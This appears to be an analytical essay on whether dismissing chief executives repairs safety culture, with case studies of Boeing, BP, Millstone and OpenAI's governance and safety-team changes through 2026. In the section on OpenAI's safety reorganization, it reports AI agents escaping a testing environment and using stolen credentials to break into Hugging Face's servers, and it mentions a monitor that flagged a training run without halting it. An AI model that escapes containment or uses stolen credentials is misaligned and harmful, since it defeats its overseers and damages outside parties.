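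Two years into Hayward's tenure, inspectors still reported safety problems at Texas City. After the explosion, OSHA had found more than 300 willful violations there and fined BP over $21 million, compared with the $77,860 it had collected from the site in the previous 20 years. In October 2009, OSHA proposed a further $87.4 million in fines, saying BP had failed to correct 270 hazards it had agreed to fix and had committed 439 new willful violations. BP disputed this, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards.

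On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. Transocean owned the rig, but BP had designed the well and made many of the decisions about it. Shortly before the explosion, the crew and BP's representatives had misread a pressure test whose results indicated that the well was not sealed. BP had no standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed management failures at BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton.

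Wilson monitored BP's five US refineries, not its offshore drilling. BP had followed the panel's advice at the sites where it had been embarrassed, but the next disaster came in another part of the company. Hayward had run that part before his promotion, so he knew the business well but was unlikely to question how it worked.

BP announced in July 2010 that Bob Dudley would replace Hayward that October. The company said the decision was mutual, though by then Hayward was the target of intense public anger. Dudley set up a central safety division whose staff could intervene in operations anywhere in the company, which addressed the narrow reach of the earlier reforms. But in September 2022, a naphtha fire killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The Baker panel had found a lack of trust at three refineries, and Toledo was the only one of them where it had not seen improvement.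 BP changed its chief executive three times between the panel's report and the fire, so any connection between the panel's finding and the fire is suggestive at best.

### Millstone and the engineer who complained

Northeast Utilities ran Millstone's three reactors and led the group that owned them. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, noticed that workers refueling Unit 1 moved all of its fuel into a storage pool at once, although the plant's safety documents assumed that they would normally move only part of it. The pool might have overheated if its cooling had failed. Galatis pressed his managers about the practice for years before petitioning the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1995. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the practice and let it continue.

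By the end of March 1996, all three reactors had shut down, and engineers were finding many other differences between the plant and its documents. The NRC later decided that none of the reactors could restart without a vote of its commissioners. An NRC review group found that Millstone's managers had not tolerated dissent and had been reluctant to admit mistakes.

In September 1996, Northeast Utilities hired Bruce Kenyon from a utility in South Carolina to run its nuclear business. He replaced many of the senior nuclear managers and borrowed managers from rival utilities. Most of those who left ranked too low to appear in databases of chief executive departures, so these databases cannot show how many were fired. The changes reached much further down the management ranks than at Boeing or BP, where the boards first replaced one person at the top.

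### The regulator's order

The NRC did not rely on the new managers alone. On October 24, 1996, weeks after Kenyon arrived, it ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent organization to oversee the plan. The NRC had to approve the choice, and it barred overseers who had previously been directly involved with the plant. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed staff, examined how managers treated people who complained, and presented its findings to the NRC in public.

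The company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that their managers handled them properly, and that the separate program for confidential complaints worked. It also had to show that senior managers could recognize when trust had broken down in a department and do something about it.

This last requirement became important in August 1997, nearly a year into Kenyon's tenure, when managers dismissed two contract workers who had raised concerns about the plant's valves. An investigation found the dismissals improper, and the company reversed its decision. It then set up a panel of executives to review serious disciplinary action before managers could carry it out. Kenyon's good intentions had not been enough to stop managers from retaliating, but someone independent was there to notice when they did.

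The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 in the spring of 1999. It lifted the order on independent oversight in 1999, once it judged that staff were willing to speak up. The company never restarted Unit 1. In 1999 it pleaded guilty to federal felonies and agreed to pay $10 million, partly for giving the NRC false information about the training of reactor operators.

Neither of the two remaining reactors has had a major accident since, but such accidents are so rare that this proves little. The overseers' and the NRC's findings before the restart are better evidence, although everyone at Millstone knew that the plant's survival depended on them. Some employees may have given reassuring answers to protect their jobs.

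### What the regulators held back

Regulators stopped operations at both Boeing and Millstone, but they used this power for different purposes.

| Organization | What regulators restricted | What they required first | Who checked whether staff could speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019–2020 | All 737 MAX flights | New software, other design changes and pilot training | The expert panel, from 2023 |
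| BP, after 2005 | No company-wide restriction | Correction of violations and an outside audit at Texas City | The Baker panel, in 2006 |
| Millstone, 1996–1999 | All three reactors | Technical corrections and proof that staff could raise concerns | Independent overseers, before the restart |
| Boeing, since 2024 | Increases in 737 MAX production | Evidence that production is under control | FAA specialists, as part of a wider review |

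The FAA had a great deal of leverage while the 737 MAX was grounded, because Boeing could not deliver the planes. The agency used that leverage to get the aircraft fixed. It could also have required independent evidence that Boeing's engineers and inspectors felt able to object, but did not. Congress instead ordered a review, which began after the planes were flying again.

A monitor's independence depends on who can end the monitoring. BP's monitor reported to BP's own board, and Boeing's ombudsperson is part of a Boeing program. Millstone's monitor, Little Harbor, was also paid by the company it watched, but the company could not end the arrangement until the NRC agreed, which made it harder for managers to ignore unwelcome findings.

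Outside oversight has weaknesses that a board cannot fix by dismissing its chief executive. It is expensive, and if staff trust the overseers more than their managers, reporting could fall once the overseers leave. Regulators also contributed to the problems in all three cases. The NRC's staff had tolerated the refueling practice, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's failed corrections. Federal OSHA carried out none of its planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries between 1995 and the Texas City explosion.

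### Reporting hazards and fixing them

The scapegoat hypothesis and the case for a fresh start can both be right, because a hazard persists if nobody reports it or if nobody fixes it. Suppose workers at Halden notice 100 hazards a year and report 40, and the maintenance crew has time to fix 30.

| Change at Halden | Hazards reported | Hazards the crew has time to fix | Hazards fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
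| None | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| A new leader whom staff trust | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| A crew twice the size | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 80 | 60 | 60 |

A new leader alone doubles the number of reports without making the plant safer, because the crew was already too busy to handle more. Unanswered reports rise from 10 to 50 a year, and workers who never hear back may stop reporting. The expert panel on Boeing worried that a lack of feedback could shorten the life of the company's safety system. A larger crew alone helps only a little, because staff are still afraid to report hazards.

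Before the door-plug accident, Boeing's main difficulty seems to have been fixing problems that people had already reported. At BP, the Baker panel thought staff were probably underreporting incidents, but the company had also failed to act on warnings it did receive. At Millstone, Galatis's managers knew about the fuel pool problem for years, and the treatment of people like him gave others a reason to keep quiet. In each case, a leader who only encouraged people to speak up would have solved at most part of the problem.

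The safety researcher James Reason, whom the expert panel quoted, warned that a bad accident can convert an organization to the "safety faith," but often not for long. He thought a safety culture grows gradually from practical measures that people keep applying. On this view, a new chief executive can help most by paying for those measures after the public has lost interest.

### What three cases can and cannot show

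The Boeing case disproves the claim that dismissing a leader always repairs a safety culture. It also shows how a cause of safety problems can outlast changes of leadership, since investigators traced one confusing rule through the tenures of three chief executives. But these cases cannot show how often dismissals succeed, because Boeing and BP are famous partly for having had a second disaster.

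Suppose 100 companies dismiss their chief executive after a serious accident and 100 similar ones do not. Over the next ten years, 10 of the first group and 20 of the second have another serious accident. Dismissal would be associated with half the risk, but a writer looking for dramatic examples would pick from the 10 and conclude that dismissals don't prevent accidents. Companies that replaced their leader and then had no more accidents attract much less attention.

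An organization's size also matters. BP ran refineries, pipelines and drilling operations in many countries, so another serious accident somewhere in the company was fairly likely whatever Hayward did. Millstone was a single site that Kenyon's managers could walk around in a day.

The Millstone case does not prove that independent oversight works, either. The plant changed its managers, corrected thousands of technical problems and hired overseers at about the same time, under the threat of permanent closure. Any of these could have caused the improvement. The 1997 dismissals are the best evidence that oversight had an effect beyond the change of leader, because they happened after the new leader had arrived.

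Selection bias affects all three cases, since the trouble that led to the leaders' removal also brought in investigators, money and new rules. We can't know how Boeing would have done if Muilenburg had stayed to finish the reforms that began under him. He might have pursued them more urgently than Calhoun did because he had more to prove, or his engineers might never have believed him.

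## OpenAI from the 2023 dismissal to 2026

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Unlike the leaders who lost their jobs at Boeing, BP and Millstone, he returned. He was back within days, and three of the four directors who had acted against him lost their seats. Since then OpenAI has closed or reorganized several safety teams, and many of the people who ran them have left. Critics often blame the events of 2023. The evidence of a connection is strong for the change of board, fairly good for some of the departures in 2024, and weak for what happened in 2026.

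### The board's reason

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control and was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors. Altman, a co-founder, had no block of votes to protect him from dismissal. The other directors in November 2023 were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders who held no shares, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders decided to dismiss Altman.

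In its announcement, OpenAI said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board said it expected a "seamless transition."

The journalist Karen Hao gives a fuller account in her book, which draws on about 300 interviews. 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's summary of the book, reports that Toner had suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing them after 12 months. Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals but the problems with his management would remain. Sutskever and Murati gave the outside directors documents and screenshots, but no single item was decisive.

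Toner had co-written a paper that said the release of ChatGPT had increased competitive pressure, while a rival, Anthropic, had held back its own chatbot. Altman was unhappy about the paper and told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should leave the board. That director denied saying so. The directors relied heavily on Altman for information about the company, so doubting his word meant questioning whether they could supervise him.

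The directors kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would block it. They did not ask him to respond to their concerns or properly consult others with a stake in the company. At a company meeting about two hours after the announcement, employees asked whether a specific event had led to the dismissal, and Sutskever said he could not give details.

### Four days in November

Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed three further departures, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated the risks of OpenAI's models. Since Madry left when the board removed Altman, the episode was not simply a contest between safety staff and Altman.

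Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and supplied most of its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman. The company then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, as Good Morning America reported. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too.

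The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. The signatories threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had money and computers and was ready to hire them. Research on joint departures suggests that some colleagues will leave with a removed leader, but here almost the whole company threatened to go at once.

The letter is poor evidence of what employees thought about the board's complaint, because the board had told them so little. Many also held shares whose value depended on the company's prospects, and each new signature made it harder for the next person to refuse.

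Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI (2023) announced a new initial board chaired by Bret Taylor, a technology executive. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats.

### What the outside review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board.

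The published summary partly supports each side. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." OODA Loop (2024) reports that Taylor described a breakdown of trust and said the old directors had acted in good faith without anticipating the instability that followed. He also said their concerns had not been about product safety or security. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, had similarly written in November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

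OpenAI did not publish the full report. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a finding that the deal was sound.

### Murati's sworn evidence

More evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, took the company and Altman to court over its conversion into a for-profit business. In May, the court saw a video deposition from Murati. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. That was incorrect, and when asked, she said she did not believe he had been telling the truth.

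Murati's testimony makes Taylor's distinction between trust and product safety look less clear. Even if a model is harmless, a false statement about its safety review is a problem of candor and also weakens the safety process. The old board could therefore have worried about honesty and safety for the same reason, without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

Murati testified under penalty of perjury, which gives her account more weight than an anonymous quotation. But she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and her account concerns a single conversation. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict does not establish who was right about the safety review.

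### Why a reversed dismissal is different

Nearly all research on forced turnover is about dismissals that took effect, but at OpenAI the leader stayed and most of the directors who had tried to supervise him left.

| | Typical completed dismissal | OpenAI, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Leaves for good | Returned after four days |
| Directors who made the decision | Mostly stay | Three of four left the board |
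| Strategy | Often in doubt until a successor sets it | Set by the same chief executive |
| What staff may conclude | The board will act on its concerns | The board could not enforce its decision |

The last row is an inference, but what it describes could affect safety. Suppose a manager at the fictional Halden Chemicals knows that Maria Voss, the chief executive, has misled the directors about a leaking reactor. The manager values telling the board at 10 points if the board then removes Voss, and at minus 5 if she stays and blocks the manager's career. Speaking up is worthwhile for the manager only if the chance that the board removes her is above one in three.

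A manager who thinks the board has a 50% chance of prevailing will speak up, because the expected gain of 5 points exceeds the expected loss of 2.5. Suppose the board then dismisses Voss over something else, the staff revolt, and she returns while the directors leave. If the manager now puts the board's chance at 20%, the expected gain is 2 points and the expected loss is 4, so the manager says nothing, even though Voss has not threatened anyone and no written rule has changed.

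A reversal could also make a company more careful. A chief executive who nearly lost the job over candor has reason to tell the next board more. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI said it would create a whistleblower hotline and strengthen its conflict-of-interest policy. Nobody has measured which effect was larger, and research on completed dismissals can't answer that question.

### The end of two safety teams in 2024

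OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

Leike wrote on X that he left because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Sutskever was more positive in public and later started his own company. His departure is the easiest to connect with Altman's dismissal, because he had voted for it and told Altman himself.

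In October 2024, Miles Brundage left OpenAI and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most work as well as people can. Brundage thought that OpenAI, other labs and the world were all unprepared. He left mainly to work on policy with more independence, a reason that does not depend on the events of 2023.

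Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety but only about 16 remained. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. His concerns began before the dismissal, but the removal of directors who cared about AGI safety helped confirm them.

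Whether ordinary turnover could explain that drop depends on the normal departure rate. If each of 30 people independently has a 15% chance of leaving in a year, the chance that 14 or more leave is about one in 26,000. If demand for AI researchers raises the normal rate to 30%, the chance is about one in 25. Both estimates would be too low if people tended to leave together. The drop was probably unusual, but its size alone isn't enough to determine why people left.

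Public criticism from former staff is an even less reliable measure. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The newsletter writer thezvi followed the dispute in *OpenAI #8*. After OpenAI released people from these agreements, they could criticize it with less risk. Some of the apparent rise in discontent after 2023 may therefore be discontent that people who left earlier had kept to themselves.

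### Safety under a research head

OpenAI's remaining safety teams have changed leaders often. The Preparedness team assesses whether models could contribute to catastrophes, such as a biological attack. Madry, who had returned to OpenAI with Altman, led it until July 2024, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Candela stepped down in spring 2025 and announced that he had become an intern at the company to write code again.

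Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024 as head of a broader group, safety systems. His work covered how models are trained to behave and tests for dangerous abilities. He left in July 2026 after a reorganization, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts the reorganization as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

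OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying that safety work should be part of building a model. A good argument for this is that a separate team may see a model only shortly before release, when fixing a problem means delaying a launch that the rest of the company has already planned. People who work alongside the developers can change the training data or stop a test much earlier.

An accident that summer supports OpenAI's argument. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents did this before any customer could use them, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

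The main weakness is that one executive is now responsible for both advancing research and being cautious about it. When a test would delay a new model, that executive may settle the disagreement instead of someone with no stake in the schedule. Boeing addressed a similar conflict by having its engineers report to a chief engineer, though that job may be closer to Glaese's than to a sales manager's.

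OpenAI had also put research and safety under one leader before the 2026 reorganization. In its announcement of November 17, 2023, the board that dismissed Altman praised Murati for already leading the company's "research, product, and safety functions." The directors most worried about oversight evidently did not consider that combination disqualifying, so it is hard to argue that only a weakened board would have allowed a joint head of research and safety.

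### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Constantin acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her first version.

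Both sides agree on much of the arrangement. Senior people in existing teams are responsible for separate risks, and apparently nobody lost a job. They disagree partly over whether several specialists who report to the same head of safety still count as a team.

Whether anyone considers the risks together matters more for safety. Suppose three specialists each approve a model because they estimate a 2% chance of a serious incident in their own area. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If the company's limit for all causes combined is 5%, the model should not pass, even though each specialist was right to find the risk in their area acceptable. Abilities can also combine. For example, a model that is fairly good at hacking could use that skill to get past the controls on a biology database.

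Jain or a committee above her could do this combined assessment. An outsider could test OpenAI's account against the Financial Times's by asking who signs the assessment, how many people work on it full time, and whether the same people did so in June. If the answers had not changed since June, OpenAI's denial would be essentially right. The Financial Times would be right if no one now signs a combined assessment, even though every specialist kept a job.

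### Three dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programs. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

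Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts.

| Person | Own account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him verbally that it was about how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. He was the technical contact for METR, and says talking to it was his job. |
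| Wang | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. |

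All three denied leaking a story to the news site The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The story concerned monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice any harmful plans in it. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, with several violations. OpenAI gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Its statement directly conflicts with Korbak's account of what he was told.

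The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Employers often keep personnel matters private, and an AI company has good reasons to control information about its models and security. Wang and Korbak also don't deny the basic events that they say OpenAI cited, though they deny that these amounted to misconduct. But a policy on sensitive information can be broad enough to cover work that managers had encouraged the month before. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the kind of information the researchers had allegedly mishandled mattered greatly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

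OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. In early 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false," according to KFGO.

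In each of these disputes, OpenAI gave conduct as the reason for the dismissals, and at least some of those dismissed suspected that the real reason was their safety work. At Millstone, an investigation settled a similar dispute over two contract workers. A review by someone with access to the evidence and no ties to either side could settle the disputes at OpenAI.

The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. If staff don't know what the three did wrong, they may avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next. This is a prediction by someone with a grievance, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, so many had been willing to take a public position on a safety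 issue before the dismissals.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. They repeated the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which employees had posted in November 2023 to support Altman's return.

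### Robinson's resignation

Days after the dismissals became public, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

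Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as models become more powerful. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of the essay, reports his account of one such failure after the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

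He also wrote that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues had practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or nuclear reactors from melting down. He wanted AI companies to borrow more from such industries and to develop better ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure for change would have to come from outside because staff were always hurrying toward the next launch.

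An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." This answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down but not the complaint about expertise, and it doesn't explain why an alarm took so long to stop a training run.

Robinson had a close view of the safety process, and his essay contains specific claims that others could check. But he is one person writing about his own former work, and his account may reflect disappointments that his colleagues did not share. Some readers online pointed out that former AI employees often develop concerns after they have become rich.

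His explanation suggests that the dismissal was not the main cause. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error." The company released ChatGPT this way in November 2022, a year before the board dismissed Altman. If this habit is the problem, it predates the dismissal, though Altman's return may have preserved it.

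### Departures at labs that kept their leaders

If the reversed dismissal drove safety staff away, similar labs that had no such dismissal should have lost fewer. The best early comparison is OpenAI itself in late 2020, about three years before the dismissal, when Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues announced that they were leaving to start what became Anthropic. Some of them had worried that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology would make it hard to keep an unsafe model out of use.

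OpenAI lost a lot of knowledge in that exit. 凤凰网, citing Hao's book, reports that about a third of the group that had scaled up the language model GPT-3 left. When OpenAI began work on GPT-4, most of the developers of its training software had gone to Anthropic, and Brockman built a new system.

Microsoft and Meta also closed teams responsible for the social effects or safety of AI, though neither company had just dismissed its chief executive. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team in the same month as Altman's dismissal, moving most of its members to generative AI work. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

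In June 2024, an open letter asked AI companies to protect employees who warn the public about risks. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI staff and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's large share may not mean that it differed from other AI companies, because former OpenAI employees helped to organize the letter and would naturally have asked people they knew. The row over non-disparagement agreements had also just given OpenAI's former staff a particular reason to sign. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* also mentions the closure, weeks earlier, of one of OpenAI's best-known safety teams.

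In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one, even though its founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stayed throughout. The flow of engineers to Anthropic therefore can't be mainly a result of what happened at OpenAI. These figures cover engineers in general, and safety researchers may have different reasons for moving.

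A proper comparison would need the number of safety staff at each lab at the start of each year and the number who left during it. Labs don't publish either number. Counting resignation letters instead gives OpenAI too much weight because journalists watch it so closely. Brockman has complained that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise."

### What can be traced to 2023

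The strength of the link to the dismissal varies from one event to another.

| Event | Evidence for or against a link | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Three directors leave, November 2023 | Part of the agreement for Altman's return | Direct |
| Sutskever leaves, May 2024 | He had voted to dismiss Altman | Probable |
| Superalignment ends, May 2024 | It lost both leaders, but Leike cited longer disputes over priorities and computing power | Partial |
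| Kokotajlo leaves, 2024 | He had earlier concerns, which the change of board reinforced | Partial |
| AGI Readiness ends, October 2024 | Brundage wanted more independence | Weak |
| Safety moves under a research head, July 2026 | One executive already led both in 2023 | Weak |
| Three researchers dismissed, October 2026 | No document or witness connects the decision with 2023 | Weak |

These judgments are based on published evidence, and private documents could change them. The ratings also fall over time, partly because more than one thing was happening to OpenAI.

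Growth is the simplest rival explanation. If 15% of staff leave each year, a company with 800 employees will lose 120 people and one with 4,000 will lose 600, even if morale hasn't changed. Growing companies also reorganize often, which could explain much of the reshuffling of teams. But growth doesn't explain why researchers such as Leike and Robinson said that safety was losing priority.

Competition explains those complaints better, and it affected OpenAI's decisions well before the dismissal. According to Hao, a rumor that Google was about to release a large language model helped persuade OpenAI's safety team to accept the launch of GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022, a rumor about an Anthropic chatbot led managers to prepare ChatGPT in about two weeks. Google did not release the model at the time, and Anthropic had no plans for an early release. The Star's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters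 report, suggests that the boom in generative AI might have arrived later without the two companies' rivalry.

The timing of the 2026 changes is consistent with OpenAI's plan to go public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, a month before it placed safety under Glaese, and its finance chief told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Constantin's first report described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining before the listing. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to simplify its management and protect confidential information more strictly. The same pressures could lead managers to treat internal critics as a risk, though nothing published shows that they did.

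Many people probably left OpenAI for better offers. Some founded well-funded rivals, and the departures extend far beyond safety teams. By TechRadar's count, the head of data centers was the fourteenth senior person to leave in 2026. If the weakening of the old board were the main cause, we would expect departures to be concentrated among those who cared most about oversight, but no reliable count shows whether they were.

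The reversed dismissal may still have made these other pressures more important. A board that is willing and able to delay a launch matters much more at a lab that makes five risky releases a year than at a lab that makes one every two years. The 2023 directors had not shown that they would use their power to delay a launch. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety specialist who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, joined their successors on the board of the foundation that oversees the company. Robinson quoted him as warning of a serious risk that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

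## Which lab safety commitments can outlast a leader

The directors of OpenAI's foundation can protect a safety commitment only if the chief executive cannot change it without them. A new leader can drop some commitments in an afternoon, but dropping others would take a shareholder vote or an act of Congress. None of the five labs discussed here (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) has permanently dismissed its chief executive since it published a safety framework. Any conclusion about which commitments would survive a dismissal is therefore an inference from the labs' documents and from how they have treated their commitments so far.

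### Five kinds of commitment

| What holds it in place | Example | Who can change it | Notice to the public | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's promise | Anthropic's pause on general releases | The chief executive | None needed | Customers and journalists |
| An internal policy | A lab's safety framework | Managers, often with the board | From the same day to 30 days afterward | Staff, and outsiders who read the lab's reports |
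| A governance rule | A trust's right to choose directors | Directors and shareholders, sometimes only with the trust's consent | Usually a public filing | Directors and investors |
| A contract | An agreement with an outside evaluator | Both parties together | Often none | The other party |
| A law | California's SB 53 | Lawmakers | Usually months of public debate | Regulators and whistleblowers |

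The hardest commitments to change are often the least demanding. A chief executive can promise to stop releasing models altogether, but neither California nor the European Union requires that.

### Promises by leaders

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is probably expensive to maintain, and a successor could end it in a day. Anthropic's safety framework lets the company pause whenever it likes but requires a delay only in narrow situations that depend on what competitors have done. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's updated web page about the framework still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026), so the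 pause had not become part of the framework.

Amodei has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees', and the evaluators have started. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time." Until Anthropic formalizes them, these actions depend largely on Amodei and the current board.

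All five labs made one promise in the same words. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what it asks of each company:

- controls on what models can do during training and after release
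- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A new chief executive's failure to hire the auditor might go unnoticed, whereas a public withdrawal would attract attention.

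### Who can amend a framework

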